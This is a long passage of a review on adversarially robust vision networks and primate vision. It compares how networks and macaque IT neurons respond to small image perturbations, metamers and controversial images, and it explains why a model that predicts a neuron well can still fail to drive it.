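Among the 43 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower DVC (a correlation of −0.70). Similarly, newer, more accurate networks have become worse at predicting IT by regression. Adversarial training made the networks very similar to one another, but no more similar to the monkeys. Hoak and colleagues report a similar result in the second version of their paper. On a map that placed networks with similar benchmark scores close together, the robust networks formed a tight cluster and the others were scattered.

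The 0.57 figure comes from a single pair of monkeys, so nobody knows how much it would vary between other pairs. It is 0.63 for V4 alone and 0.41 for IT alone. The network scores in the table are for both areas combined, so 0.57 is the right comparison.

The method also assumes that the brain reads out categories with a weighted sum of neural activity. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, so the researchers calculated the "decisions" from that activity. If monkeys use IT activity in a nonlinear way, they and the networks could behave similarly despite a low DVC. The gap also appeared with a simpler measure of how often two systems give the same answers beyond chance. Qian and colleagues obtained 0.22 for the two monkeys and 0.13 for networks and monkeys, though this measure also relied on linear decoding.

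### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked which changes to an image have no effect on a network. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart. For example, if a unit adds up two pixels, the pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) are metamers for it because both add up to 1. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they generated metamers for whole networks and showed them to people.

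Researchers started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activity at a chosen stage of the network nearly matched the activity for a photograph, such as one of a dog. The later stages then matched too, so the network classified the new image as a dog. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. If the network discarded only information that people also discard, people should have recognised the dog too.

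For all ten standard networks in the main tests, people recognised fewer of the images that were matched to later stages. At the latest stages they did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help.

Metamers and adversarial images reveal opposite errors, so correcting one need not correct the other. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer but not a person's. A metamer can change a person's answer while leaving the network's the same. Adversarial training did make metamers more recognisable to people, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But how robust a network was mattered less than whether it had been adversarially trained. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability had a rank correlation of 0.73, mostly because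 the adversarially trained networks did better on both. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

In the same experiment, Feather and colleagues compared an AlexNet that had a VOneBlock, which simulates V1, with an AlexNet that had a simple low-pass filter, which blurs away fine detail. Many networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only some of the values, which can cause an error called aliasing. For example, keeping every second value in a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, but after a shift of one pixel it gives 1, 1, 1. Averaging neighbouring pixels first gives 0.5 throughout in both cases.

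The two networks were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. But people recognised the low-pass network's metamers much more often, especially those from intermediate stages. The low-pass filter, which was not fitted to V1, therefore gave about as much robustness and more humanlike invariances. This result comes from one small network design, and metamers from the last stages remained hard to recognise.

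Brain-Score results did not predict which networks would have recognisable metamers. Correlations with the V4 and IT scores were modest, and no correlation with the V1, V2, V4 or IT score was significant after correction for multiple tests. The measurements were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92 with the IT score.

Passing the metamer test proves little by itself, because a network that merely copied its input would pass. Its only metamers would be the original pictures. Failing is more informative, but the comparison is uneven because nobody can calculate metamers for an individual person, who might have blind spots that other people lack. Feather and colleagues think such blind spots are unlikely to explain the whole gap between networks and people, because adversarial training and blurring both reduced it. Much of the problem is specific to each network, however, because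 the metamers that people failed to recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too.

### Controversial images

Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks with controversial images, made to produce confident disagreement between two classifiers. They started with a program that generates pictures of ImageNet categories from a list of numbers. An evolutionary search varied these numbers, kept the versions that worked best, and repeated the process for up to 500 rounds. It tried to minimise

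loss = −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

where p₁(A) is the probability that the first classifier gives to category A, and p₂(B) is the probability that the second gives to category B. The loss is small only if, for example, one classifier is confident that it sees a lion and the other that it sees a race car. The search did not use gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

The team made 1,008 such images from the six pairs of four adversarially trained classifiers. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image by choosing between the two categories. The classifiers predicted individual choices correctly 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority choice of the other nine people matched the individual's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers predicted their choice no better than chance.

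None of the four classifiers stood out as closer to human judgement, which is more informative than their scores being near 50 percent. The two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over all four had to be about 50 percent. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the rest. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier predicted 85.5 to 87.9 percent of them.

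It is fairer to test classifiers on images they had no part in making. On images made with the other classifiers, the original four matched 64.6 to 72.0 percent of human choices. Seventeen additional robust classifiers averaged 67.3 percent on the full set, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Among these seventeen, robustness was unrelated to how well a classifier matched people.

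This comparison probably still favours people somewhat, because Reznik and colleagues selected images on which robust classifiers disagreed but did not look for images that would divide people in the same way. All 21 classifiers were adversarially trained, so the study cannot show whether ordinary networks would have done worse. In a 2020 study with small images, which Reznik and colleagues describe, people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network closer to human judgement, as it did with metamers and as it does when researchers use networks to design images that drive neurons. Further gains in robustness may not bring it any closer.

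### Which results conflict

The studies differ in how they measured the match, in which brain area and with which attack.

| Study | Measure of match | Area | Attack | Link with robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello and colleagues | Regression | Macaque V1 | Weak PGD | Strong |
| Hoak and colleagues | Average of neural benchmarks | V1 to IT | AutoAttack, up to 1/255 | Weak |
| Shao and colleagues | Training to match scans | Human V1 to later areas | PGD, several sizes | Positive, stronger for later areas |
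| McNeal and Ratan Murty | Regression | Human face, body and scene areas | Attacks on predicted responses | Equal fit, unequal robustness |
| Qian and colleagues | DVC | Macaque V4 and IT | None; compared training methods | No gain from adversarial training |
| Feather and colleagues | Human recognition of metamers | None | L-infinity 4/255 and L2 3 | Mostly between training methods |
| Reznik and colleagues | Human choices | None | PGD at 4/255 | None among robust networks |

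Some of the findings that appear to conflict are compatible. Adversarially trained networks can predict V1 better without having more monkey-like decision variables in V4 and IT, because V1 responds to local edges and the decision variables concern whole objects. Training networks to match IT makes them more robust, while adversarial training does not increase DVC. Both can be true because a network can become robust in several ways, only some of which require IT-like features.

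The two studies disagree about how strongly V1 fit correlates with robustness. The 2020 comparison found a correlation of 0.73 even among ordinary networks, whereas a chart in the second version of Hoak and colleagues' paper suggests that no benchmark has a correlation much above 0.4. The studies used different networks and different attacks. Repeating the 2020 attacks on the 144 newer networks would show which of these differences explains the gap.

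The results for brain scans also conflict. Training networks to match human scans made them more robust, but existing networks that scored higher on scan benchmarks tended to be less robust. The two studies may have measured different kinds of match, because the benchmarks compare patterns of similarity between pictures, whereas the training acted directly on one layer. The training experiment is better evidence about cause because it deliberately changed how well networks matched the scans and included controls.

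For V4 and IT, studies using different measures disagree. Hoak and colleagues found that robust networks tended to score higher on regression benchmarks for these areas, at least under the weaker attacks. Qian and colleagues used DVC and found no advantage for adversarially trained networks, on recordings that those benchmarks also include. Regression counts any predictable part of the neurons' responses, while DVC counts only the part that separates categories. Robust networks may therefore share more features with these areas without using them to distinguish objects as a monkey's neurons do. Scoring the same networks with both measures would test this.

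## How small image changes move neurons in monkey IT

Regression scores and DVC both come from responses to ordinary pictures, so neither can measure how IT neurons would respond to a picture designed to disturb them. Guo and colleagues had objected that primate vision never faced the kind of attack that networks face, and they devised one for individual recording sites in macaque IT.

### Attacking a neuron through a model of it

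Guo and colleagues could not calculate gradients for a living neuron, so they attacked a stand-in. They recorded a site's responses to natural images and fitted an encoding model to predict them. For each image x, they then used the model's gradients to search for the small perturbation that should change the site's response most:

δ* = the δ with an L2 norm of at most ε that maximises | m(x + δ) − m(x) |

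Here m is the model's predicted response. They showed the monkey the original and the perturbed image and recorded the real responses, r. The site's sensitivity can be written as

S(ε) = average over images of | r(x + δ*) − r(x) | / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to unperturbed images. Dividing by σ puts every site on the scale of its own normal response range, which also allows a comparison with network units, whose activity is not in spikes. If σ is 40 spikes per second and a perturbation raises the response from 100 to 160, that image contributes 1.5. A network unit with a standard deviation of 0.2 that rises by 0.3 also gets 1.5.

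The team repeated this cycle over six days, refitting the model after each round of recordings. An attack tends to find images where the model's prediction is extreme, and often wrong. Refitting the model to the neuron's real responses to those images corrects it before the next attack.

The result is still a lower bound on the neuron's sensitivity, because δ* is the worst perturbation the search found for the model, and another of the same size might change the neuron's response more.

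### Results from 21 sites

The 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The measured sensitivity of the neurons is a lower bound, so a better attack on them would shrink the gap to the standard ResNet50 and widen the gap to the adversarially trained networks. The finding that IT neurons are no more robust than adversarially trained units is therefore more secure than the finding that they are more robust than standard units, and it contradicts the belief that copying the brain's neurons would give networks extra robustness.

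Perturbations with an L2 norm of about 10 drove sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from their preferred categories. One site that normally responded most to pressure gauges responded even more to slightly altered pictures of dogs. An L2 norm of 10, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about 6.6 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At a tenth of that size, people trying to detect the perturbation scored 51 percent, close to guessing.

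Guo and colleagues called this an apparent paradox, since primate perception seems robust although the neurons underlying it are not.

### Why a sensitive neuron need not mean a sensitive animal

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is a paradox only if IT codes object categories sparsely, with each category depending on a few neurons. In that case, making a "pressure gauge" neuron fire at a picture of a dog should make the monkey see a pressure gauge. They assume the monkey still saw a dog, and conclude that the category must be spread over many neurons.

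They also argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. Suppose the brain tells dogs from gauges by adding up the responses of 200 neurons, and each neuron's response differs between the two categories by half a standard deviation. The sums then differ by 100. An attack on a dog image that raises only one neuron's response, by 5 standard deviations, moves the sum by just 5, so the animal still sees a dog. An attack that shifts every neuron by 0.5 toward its gauge response moves the sum by 100, so the animal sees a gauge even though no single neuron has changed much.

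The logic is sound, and it fits the decoding studies, in which identifying objects accurately takes many IT neurons. But Guo and colleagues did not measure the monkey's own judgments, so Lonnqvist and colleagues had to assume that the monkey was unaffected, and their conclusion about sparse coding depends on that assumption. The monkey's perception may have changed, and primate vision may be less robust than people thought.

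Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing whether an image change that changes the response at one site also changes responses in the rest of the population, and whether changes in the population's responses affect what the animal or person reports.

### Moving one site while its neighbours stay still

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to control several sites at once. On the first day, they recorded a monkey's responses to more than 10,000 natural images, usually from about ten reliable IT sites. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to these sites and computed perturbations for new images. On the second day, they showed the monkey the new images with and without the perturbations. They ran six of these two-day experiments in three monkeys.

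Each experiment had target directions, such as "raise site 1 and leave the others alone" or "raise sites 2, 5 and 7 together". If Δ is the list of changes in the n sites' responses and û is the target direction, with length 1, then

intended effect = Δ · û

side effect = length of [ Δ − (Δ · û) û ] / √(n − 1)

Suppose site 1 of three is the target, and the responses change by 3, 1 and −1. The intended effect is 3 and the side effect is √2/√2 = 1, so the ratio is 3 to 1. The researchers first rescaled the responses to remove correlations between sites and express changes in standard deviations (σ). A site's normal range, from lowest to highest response, is about 4σ.

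The typical intended effect was 2.7σ, with a ratio to side effects of 2.6 to 1. Side effects differed in direction from image to image and partly cancelled, so the ratio rose to 4.9 to 1 when the researchers averaged the changes over images. In one population of seven sites, they targeted three sites in turn:

| Target site | Range for original images (spikes/s) | Average for perturbed images (spikes/s) | Average change |
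|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

Each site rose strongly only when it was the target. (The rates are high partly because they combine several neurons.)

The perturbations had to be tailored to each image because, according to the model, no single pattern added to every picture would have a consistent effect. They also worked on rapid sequences of image crops that imitated how eyes jump around a scene. As a demonstration, the researchers used eleven target directions across six sites to "write" the letters MIT in the pattern of response changes, and the letters were recognisable in the recordings.

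This is good evidence for one part of Lonnqvist and colleagues' account, that an image change can push one site's activity beyond its normal range while hardly affecting other recorded sites. But the recordings reveal little about the rest of IT, which has roughly 10 million neurons. The perturbation could have changed the activity of many unrecorded neurons, including ones that matter for recognising the object.

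Gaziv and colleagues thought the perturbations looked nearly imperceptible, and suggested that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same percept. That would explain how perception can stay stable even though IT neurons are sensitive to small image changes. But they relied on their own viewing of the images and left tests of perception to future work.

The model also predicted more precise control than the monkeys' neurons showed. Some of this shortfall may come from fitting the mapping between model and neurons. The researchers simulated a "digital monkey" by sampling units from the same network as the model, so the two differed only in the fitted mapping. Precision was still five times lower than predicted, even with a fitting set as large as ImageNet.

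### Faces that change category

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, had already tested the same altered pictures on neurons in two monkeys and on human observers. They recorded from face patches, the parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. They tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, monkey faces like human faces, and random noise like a human face.

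Some of the team's methods used an encoding model of 22 neurons from one monkey. The "pattern" method altered a picture until the model's predicted response matched the average response of all 22 neurons to the target category. The "single-neuron" method maximised the predicted response of one neuron that seemed to prefer monkey-like features, and was tried only on human faces. Other methods blended the picture with one from the target category, or with a version of itself that a network called CycleGAN had translated into that category. The team also made adversarial images for a group of 14 convolutional networks.

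Yuan and colleagues trained classifiers on neural responses to unaltered pictures to read a category from the neurons. The classifiers identified new human and monkey faces with about 98 percent accuracy. People saw each picture for at least a second and chose between two categories. The table gives the percentage of pictures that changed category with the best method, at the largest image change tested.

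| Change | Monkey neurons | People |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21 | 64 |
| Monkey face to human face | 69 | 77 |
| Noise to human face | 91 | 94 |

The neural results are less impressive than they look. Blurring and other untargeted changes also made the classifiers label monkey faces as human, so the 69 percent may reflect a fault in the classifiers. For human faces, the best method was blending with the CycleGAN version, which achieved 21 percent, but the same pixel changes turned upside down achieved 16 percent, which was not significantly lower. Turning noise into a face worked well, but the best method was simple blending, so the neurons may just have been responding to a faint face.

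The judgments of human faces are more informative. People mistook 64 percent of the human faces altered with the pattern method for monkey faces, while the monkey-neuron classifiers mistook only 19 percent. Both versions of the single-neuron method fooled people at least 46 percent of the time, compared with at most 14 percent for untargeted changes. So an image change designed to excite one IT neuron can change what a person reports.

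That goes against the idea that perception is always more stable than the neurons' responses, but it does not refute Lonnqvist and colleagues. The single-neuron method did not hold other neurons' responses constant, and features that excite a neuron tuned to monkey faces probably excite many similar neurons as well. The image changes were also much larger than those Guo and colleagues used. People may be easier to fool than the classifiers because their choices draw on the whole visual system, whereas the classifiers used only a small sample of face neurons.

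The adversarial images made for networks had almost no effect on the neurons or on people. Yuan and colleagues estimate that networks changed their answers at thresholds more than 100 times lower than those of primates, measured by mean squared error, which squares each pixel's change. In L2 terms, the gap between networks and people is about 19-fold for human faces and 11-fold for monkey faces. The true gap is probably smaller, since the researchers could optimise the images for networks much more easily than for primates.

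### Human category judgments

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced larger effects on people with smaller image changes. They used versions of ResNet50 to compute the changes to photographs. The 119 participants, who took part online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The researchers corrected for random answers by measuring how often each person made mistakes on simple shapes.

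Random noise with an L2 norm of up to 30 barely affects human recognition; two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. At a norm of 30, perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network stopped people from reporting the original category about 90 percent of the time. When the perturbations were designed to produce a particular new category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Perturbations from a standard ResNet50 had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on brief viewing.

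To compare people with networks fairly, Gaziv and colleagues also tested the perturbations on a second network of the same kind, trained from a different starting point. To be equally disrupted, people needed perturbations about twice as strong as the second network did. IT neurons were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Perception may therefore be somewhat less sensitive to small image changes than individual neurons are, as Lonnqvist and colleagues would expect, but the difference looks modest. This comparison between people and monkeys is rough, and a better attack could make people look more sensitive.

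The table compares the main results by how much each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 255, would change if the perturbation were spread evenly over the image.

| Study | Change per value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.7 | People score 51% at detecting it |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1.4 | Networks take half of human faces for monkey faces |
| Guo and colleagues | 6.6 | IT sites respond more than to their preferred categories |
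| Gaziv and colleagues (2023) | 20 | People stop reporting the original category about 90% of the time |
| Yuan and colleagues | 27 | People take half of human faces for monkey faces |

A person who gives a new answer may not be making the same kind of error as a network. The 2023 study also perturbed images of pure noise, and people reported the target category 70 percent of the time, although some of those pictures were unconvincing. Noise contains no animal, so the perturbation must have added something recognisable. A perturbation may likewise add faint features of a bird to a photograph of a dog, and someone who answers "bird" may be describing what is now in the picture.

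Forced-choice tasks can also overstate how much people and networks agree. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that this agreement partly reflected guessing among a few possible answers from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. This is less of a concern for the 2023 results, because perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect in the same nine-way task.

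Some evidence suggests that weaker perturbations matter too. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that subtle changes made to fool networks also influence people. Most people could still name the object correctly, because an influence can be much weaker than a change of category. Shared effects also do not mean that people and networks divide up categories in the same way. Reznik and colleagues point out that a perturbation can carry over to people or to IT even if the systems correspond only in part.

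### From IT activity to a monkey's report

Researchers can test whether a local change in IT activity affects what an animal perceives by stimulating IT directly. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) made IT neurons in two macaques sensitive to light and used a small LED to activate about one cubic millimetre of tissue at a time. The monkeys looked at a picture, then reported whether stimulation had occurred. After training, they were right about 90 percent of the time.

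The monkeys seem to have detected stimulation by a change in what they saw. When the researchers first made the picture change briefly during each trial, the monkeys often mistook this for stimulation, and false alarms rose from 8 to 39 percent in one monkey and from 5 to 38 percent in the other. They learned to tell the two apart within a day. The researchers then evolved image changes that the monkeys continued to confuse with stimulation. For each monkey, two runs at the same place in IT, with the same starting picture, produced similar images.

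So the rest of the visual system does not simply average away a local change in IT. But a cubic millimetre contains many thousands of neurons, and the LED drives many of them together, whereas Guo and colleagues aimed at one recording site. The monkeys also had to notice a disturbance rather than name an object, and an animal might notice that a dog looks odd but still recognize it as a dog.

*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing recognition. Two monkeys matched a picture to one of two alternatives while electrodes stimulated IT sites that a model had selected to bias the choice. In the first experiment, the model predicted fairly well which sites would have larger effects (correlations of 0.58 and 0.53), but overall the choices did not shift significantly in the intended direction. In the second, with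 one monkey, the choices shifted as intended (p = 0.043), but the model did not predict which sites would work best (a correlation of 0.09). So far, the bias from stimulating a chosen site is small and unreliable compared with the large changes in firing that image perturbations produce.

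## Predicting neurons compared with driving them

Gaziv and colleagues controlled IT sites with images computed from an adversarially trained ResNet50. A standard ResNet50 often predicts their responses about as well, as do many other networks now that prediction scores have levelled off. If those scores captured everything about a neuron's tuning, researchers could use any of these networks to make the images.

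Driving a neuron is a harder test of a model than predicting the neuron's responses to held-out photographs. Those photographs rarely separate features that usually occur together, such as fur and animals, so a model can rely on the wrong feature and still predict almost as well. To drive a neuron, researchers search for image changes that strongly alter the model's prediction. If the model relies on a feature that doesn't affect the neuron, the search exaggerates that feature, and the neuron does not respond as predicted.

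### Feature accentuation

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50 as models of neurons in macaque face patches. They recorded from two macaques and fitted encoding models to each site's responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to other photographs almost equally well at many of the sites.

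The team then used feature accentuation, a technique that alters a photograph to strengthen or weaken the features an encoding model uses. The model's fitted weights define a direction among the layer's units, which the team calls the encoding axis. The method uses the model's gradients to change the photograph's pixels until the predicted response reaches a chosen level. The team made 11 versions of each of 10 photographs, with predicted responses ranging from below to above the response to the original. If a model predicted 60 spikes per second for a photograph, for example, the targets might be 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 110. The monkeys saw the images the next day.

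A series of graded images is a more demanding test of a model than a single image meant to excite a neuron as much as possible, because the firing rate has to rise and fall as predicted. The method also alters the photograph using only the encoding model. Some other methods rely on a separate image generator, which tends to produce realistic pictures and could hide a model's mistakes.

In the first monkey, the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.855 for images made from the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for images made from the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. A correlation of 0.855 accounts for about 73 percent of the variance in the responses, and one of 0.470 for about 22 percent. The networks differed this much even though their earlier prediction scores were similar.

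The images made from the adversarially trained network mainly changed the contours of faces, while those from the standard network changed textures such as hair and fur. Hair usually accompanies a face in photographs, so a model that relies on hair can still predict a face neuron's responses well.

These results come from only five sites per monkey, which the researchers chose for their reliability, and all lay in face patches. A network that relies on contours may have an advantage there that it would lose in a part of IT that responds more to texture. The correlation also ignores the size of the effect. A site whose firing rose from 59 to 61 spikes per second in 11 equal steps would have a correlation of 1, even if the model had predicted a rise from 10 to 110.

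A second experiment makes it less likely that the adversarially trained network did better just because its images differed more from the original photographs. Such networks generally need larger image changes to reach a given prediction. The researchers made controversial images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that firing rose when the adversarially trained network predicted a rise and the standard network predicted a fall, and fell when the predictions were reversed. Larger image changes could explain a larger effect, but not why firing moved in the direction that the adversarially trained network predicted.

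The choice of regression method does not seem to have hidden a difference in prediction either. The team used both ridge regression and lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and the two networks predicted neurons' responses to new photographs about equally well with each.

### More animals and more networks

The same group then extended the test to five macaques and ten networks, as Wang describes in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025). The recordings came from the front part of IT, V4, and V3, an area next to V2. The researchers again made images at 11 levels from ten photographs.

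All the networks except AlexNet predicted neurons' responses to natural images about equally well. But only adversarially trained versions of ResNet and a vision transformer consistently produced images that changed firing in the intended steps, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels. Those correlations are for the best channels, not an average, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.855. Still, the result shows that the advantage of adversarial training isn't limited to ResNet50 or to face patches. The adversarially trained networks again changed the shapes in images more, while the other networks changed the textures more.

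The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) presents this larger line of work. Some of the 11 target firing rates were far outside a neuron's normal range. Ordinary photographs do not produce such rates, so held-out photographs cannot test a model's predictions for them.

### Why a good predictor can fail to drive a neuron

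Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain the difference with a simplified linear model. Suppose that a neuron's response is a weighted sum of image features x, with true weights w, and that regression has learned the weights v:

neuron's response = w · x

predicted response = v · x

If the features vary independently across natural images, and the variance of feature i is σᵢ², the average squared error of the prediction is

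Σᵢ σᵢ² (vᵢ − wᵢ)²

An error in a weight therefore matters little if natural images hardly vary in that feature. But to drive the neuron, researchers change the image along the learned weights themselves. For a step of length 1 in that direction,

predicted change = |v|

actual change = (w · v) / |v|

The variances do not appear in these two formulas, so an error in the weight of a feature that hardly varies counts in full.

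Suppose a linear model predicts a neuron's response from two features with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The true weights are (1, 0) and the learned weights are (1, 10), so the model gives a large weight to a feature the neuron ignores. The prediction error is 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01 and the variance of the neuron's response is 1, so the model explains 99 percent of the variance. But the model predicts that a step of length 1 along the learned weights will change the response by √101, or about 10, when the actual change is 1/√101, or about 0.1.

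This step takes the image far outside the range of ordinary photographs. The second feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the step changes it by almost 1, or about 100 standard deviations. The table shows the results for other images. All values are relative to an average photograph.

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Predicted response | Neuron's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph | 1 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1 |
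| Made from the learned weights | 0.10 | 0.995 | 10.05 | 0.10 |
| Made from the true weights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Controversial | −1 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 |

The third row matches the group's finding that some networks that cannot be used to drive neurons still predict which images made using other networks will drive them. Those images mostly change features that vary a lot in photographs, and the networks that fail to drive neurons have learned roughly the right weights for these features. In the last row, the model predicts a strong response but the neuron responds less than usual, as in the experiment with controversial images.

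Such a large error can arise from fitting to noisy data. With n images and noise of variance s², the typical error of ordinary regression in the weight of feature i is

s / (σᵢ √n)

With 100 images and noise of variance 1, the error in the estimated weight is 0.1 for the first feature and 10 for the second. With 800 images, the errors fall to about 0.035 and 3.5. If the second weight were off by 3.5, the actual change would still be only about 7 percent of the predicted change.

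In natural images, fine detail contributes much less variance than coarse structure, so the weights on fine detail are especially prone to error. Wang and colleagues found that networks that fail at control tend to produce fine, high-frequency patterns, as this account predicts. They also predicted which weights will be least reliable for a given number of images, number of features and noise level, using random matrix theory, which describes how errors behave when there are many features.

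Ridge regression would largely correct the two-feature example by shrinking the second weight. It is less effective for a real layer, which can have many thousands of features. If 10,000 features each had an error of only 0.1, the combined length of the errors would again be 10. Researchers also usually choose the penalty strength that gives the best predictions, which may not give the best control.

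The same reasoning applies to features that each vary a lot but nearly always occur together. Suppose face contours and hair both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. A model that uses only hair would then predict almost perfectly how a neuron that responds only to contours responds to photographs. The difference between the two features has a variance of 0.02, so few photographs show one without the other. If researchers use the model to try to drive the neuron by adding hair without changing the contours, the neuron's response does not change.

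Gaziv and colleagues' simulated "digital monkey" supports part of this explanation, because its loss of precision came only from the fitted weights. The simulation used an adversarially trained network, so adversarial training does not remove the problem entirely.

Gaziv and colleagues' model predicted average effects of roughly 4 to 10 standard deviations, depending on the target direction, but the typical effect in real monkeys was 2.7. The model was better at predicting which directions would be easiest to drive than how large the effects would be. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that the effects in real monkeys also fell short because individual brains differ and because the network may be a wrong model of the ventral stream.

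The linear account assumes that a neuron's true tuning lies mostly along the directions in which natural images vary. This may not hold for every neuron, because small, carefully chosen image changes strongly affect IT sites. For such a neuron, a large weight on a rare feature could be correct, and only an experiment with new images could test whether it is.

### Why adversarial training may help

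The regression account explains how control can fail, but not by itself why adversarially trained networks do better. I think they do better mainly because adversarial training makes their units less sensitive to small pixel changes. A slight change in fine detail then has little effect on the encoding model's prediction, even if regression has given some units the wrong weights. To reach a target response, the search has to change larger structures such as contours. These vary more across photographs, so the recordings better constrain the weights of the units that respond to them.

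Attempts to predict network units from neural activity also suggest that standard networks have features that IT lacks. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes an experiment in which Muzellec and Kar found this harder than predicting neurons from units, though it worked better for adversarially trained networks. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks may have many dimensions that each carry little variance, so measures dominated by high-variance dimensions barely reflect them.

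Muzellec and Kar's result could partly reflect how few neurons researchers record. A unit may be unpredictable because the neurons that share its feature were not recorded. But this limitation applies to both kinds of network, so it does not easily explain the difference between them.

Limiting the number of units in the regression can also reveal differences that don't show up in the usual score, and it requires no new recordings. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two models could make identical predictions for every image and still encode the information differently. A single unit in one network might respond like the neuron, while in another network it might take a combination of hundreds of units to match the neuron's responses.

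To measure how directly a network represents what a neuron responds to, the researchers used lasso to select a small number of units and then predicted the neuron's responses from those units with ridge regression. Trained networks generally differed more clearly from untrained ones when the regression could use very few units. This is a useful check, but it cannot replace a control experiment, because a selected unit could still be responding to hair rather than faces if the two always appear together in the photographs.

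### Encoding models that are fragile in different directions

McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted encoding models to human brain scans. The models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in their sensitivity to small perturbations. The researchers also tested whether the models were sensitive to the same perturbations.

They used scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. They fitted the models on 485 photographs and tested them on the other 515. To compare models, they averaged the responses of the 50 most reliable and predictable voxels in each area and computed one perturbation per image, with an L2 norm of 5. Spread evenly over the image, this changes each pixel value by about 3/255.

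Suppose two models make predictions from an image with only two pixels. The first model's prediction rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first pixel and does not depend on the second. The second model's prediction depends on the second pixel in the same way, and not on the first. Increasing the first pixel by 0.1 raises the first model's prediction by 0.3 and leaves the second model's prediction unchanged. The models are equally sensitive, but a perturbation made for one does not affect the other.

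For the standard networks, a perturbation that strongly changed one model's prediction usually had little effect on the others. Perturbations made from adversarially trained networks transferred better to other models, although they still had the largest effect on the model used to make them.

One perturbation per image might miss other directions in which two models are similarly sensitive. McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore calculated how each of the 50 voxel predictions would change with every pixel. These values form a table called the Jacobian, J, and for a small perturbation δ

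change in predicted responses ≈ J δ

The researchers used each model's Jacobian to find the 50 independent directions in pixel space that affected the model most. These directions overlapped little between standard networks, and the most sensitive directions of two such networks were nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values are also nearly at right angles, so the models had little more in common than chance would produce. The adversarially trained networks shared more of their sensitive directions with one another, but only a modest part with the standard networks.

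The weak transfer is compatible with the finding that adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others, because the two tests measure different things. A small shift can change a classifier's answer if the image was already near the boundary between two categories, whereas McNeal and Ratan Murty measured how far a predicted response moved. They also used a single attack step, which isolates the direction in which a model is initially most sensitive.

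The researchers then allowed the perturbations to grow until each model's prediction had changed by the same amount. Adversarially trained networks needed much larger perturbations, but the resulting images made sense. Perturbations aimed at the face area made pictures look either more like faces or less like them. The method raised the scene area's predicted response by turning people into parts of the background, and lowered it by blurring or removing parts of the scene. Perturbations from the standard networks were so small that they hardly changed how the pictures looked.

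The larger perturbations from adversarially trained networks also affected other models, and did so more than random noise of the same size, so size alone does not explain the transfer. Some of the similarity among these networks may come from their shared design, because all were versions of ResNet50 that differed only in the adversarial training. A comparison across several designs, like the one Wang made with monkeys, would be better evidence that such training has a general effect.

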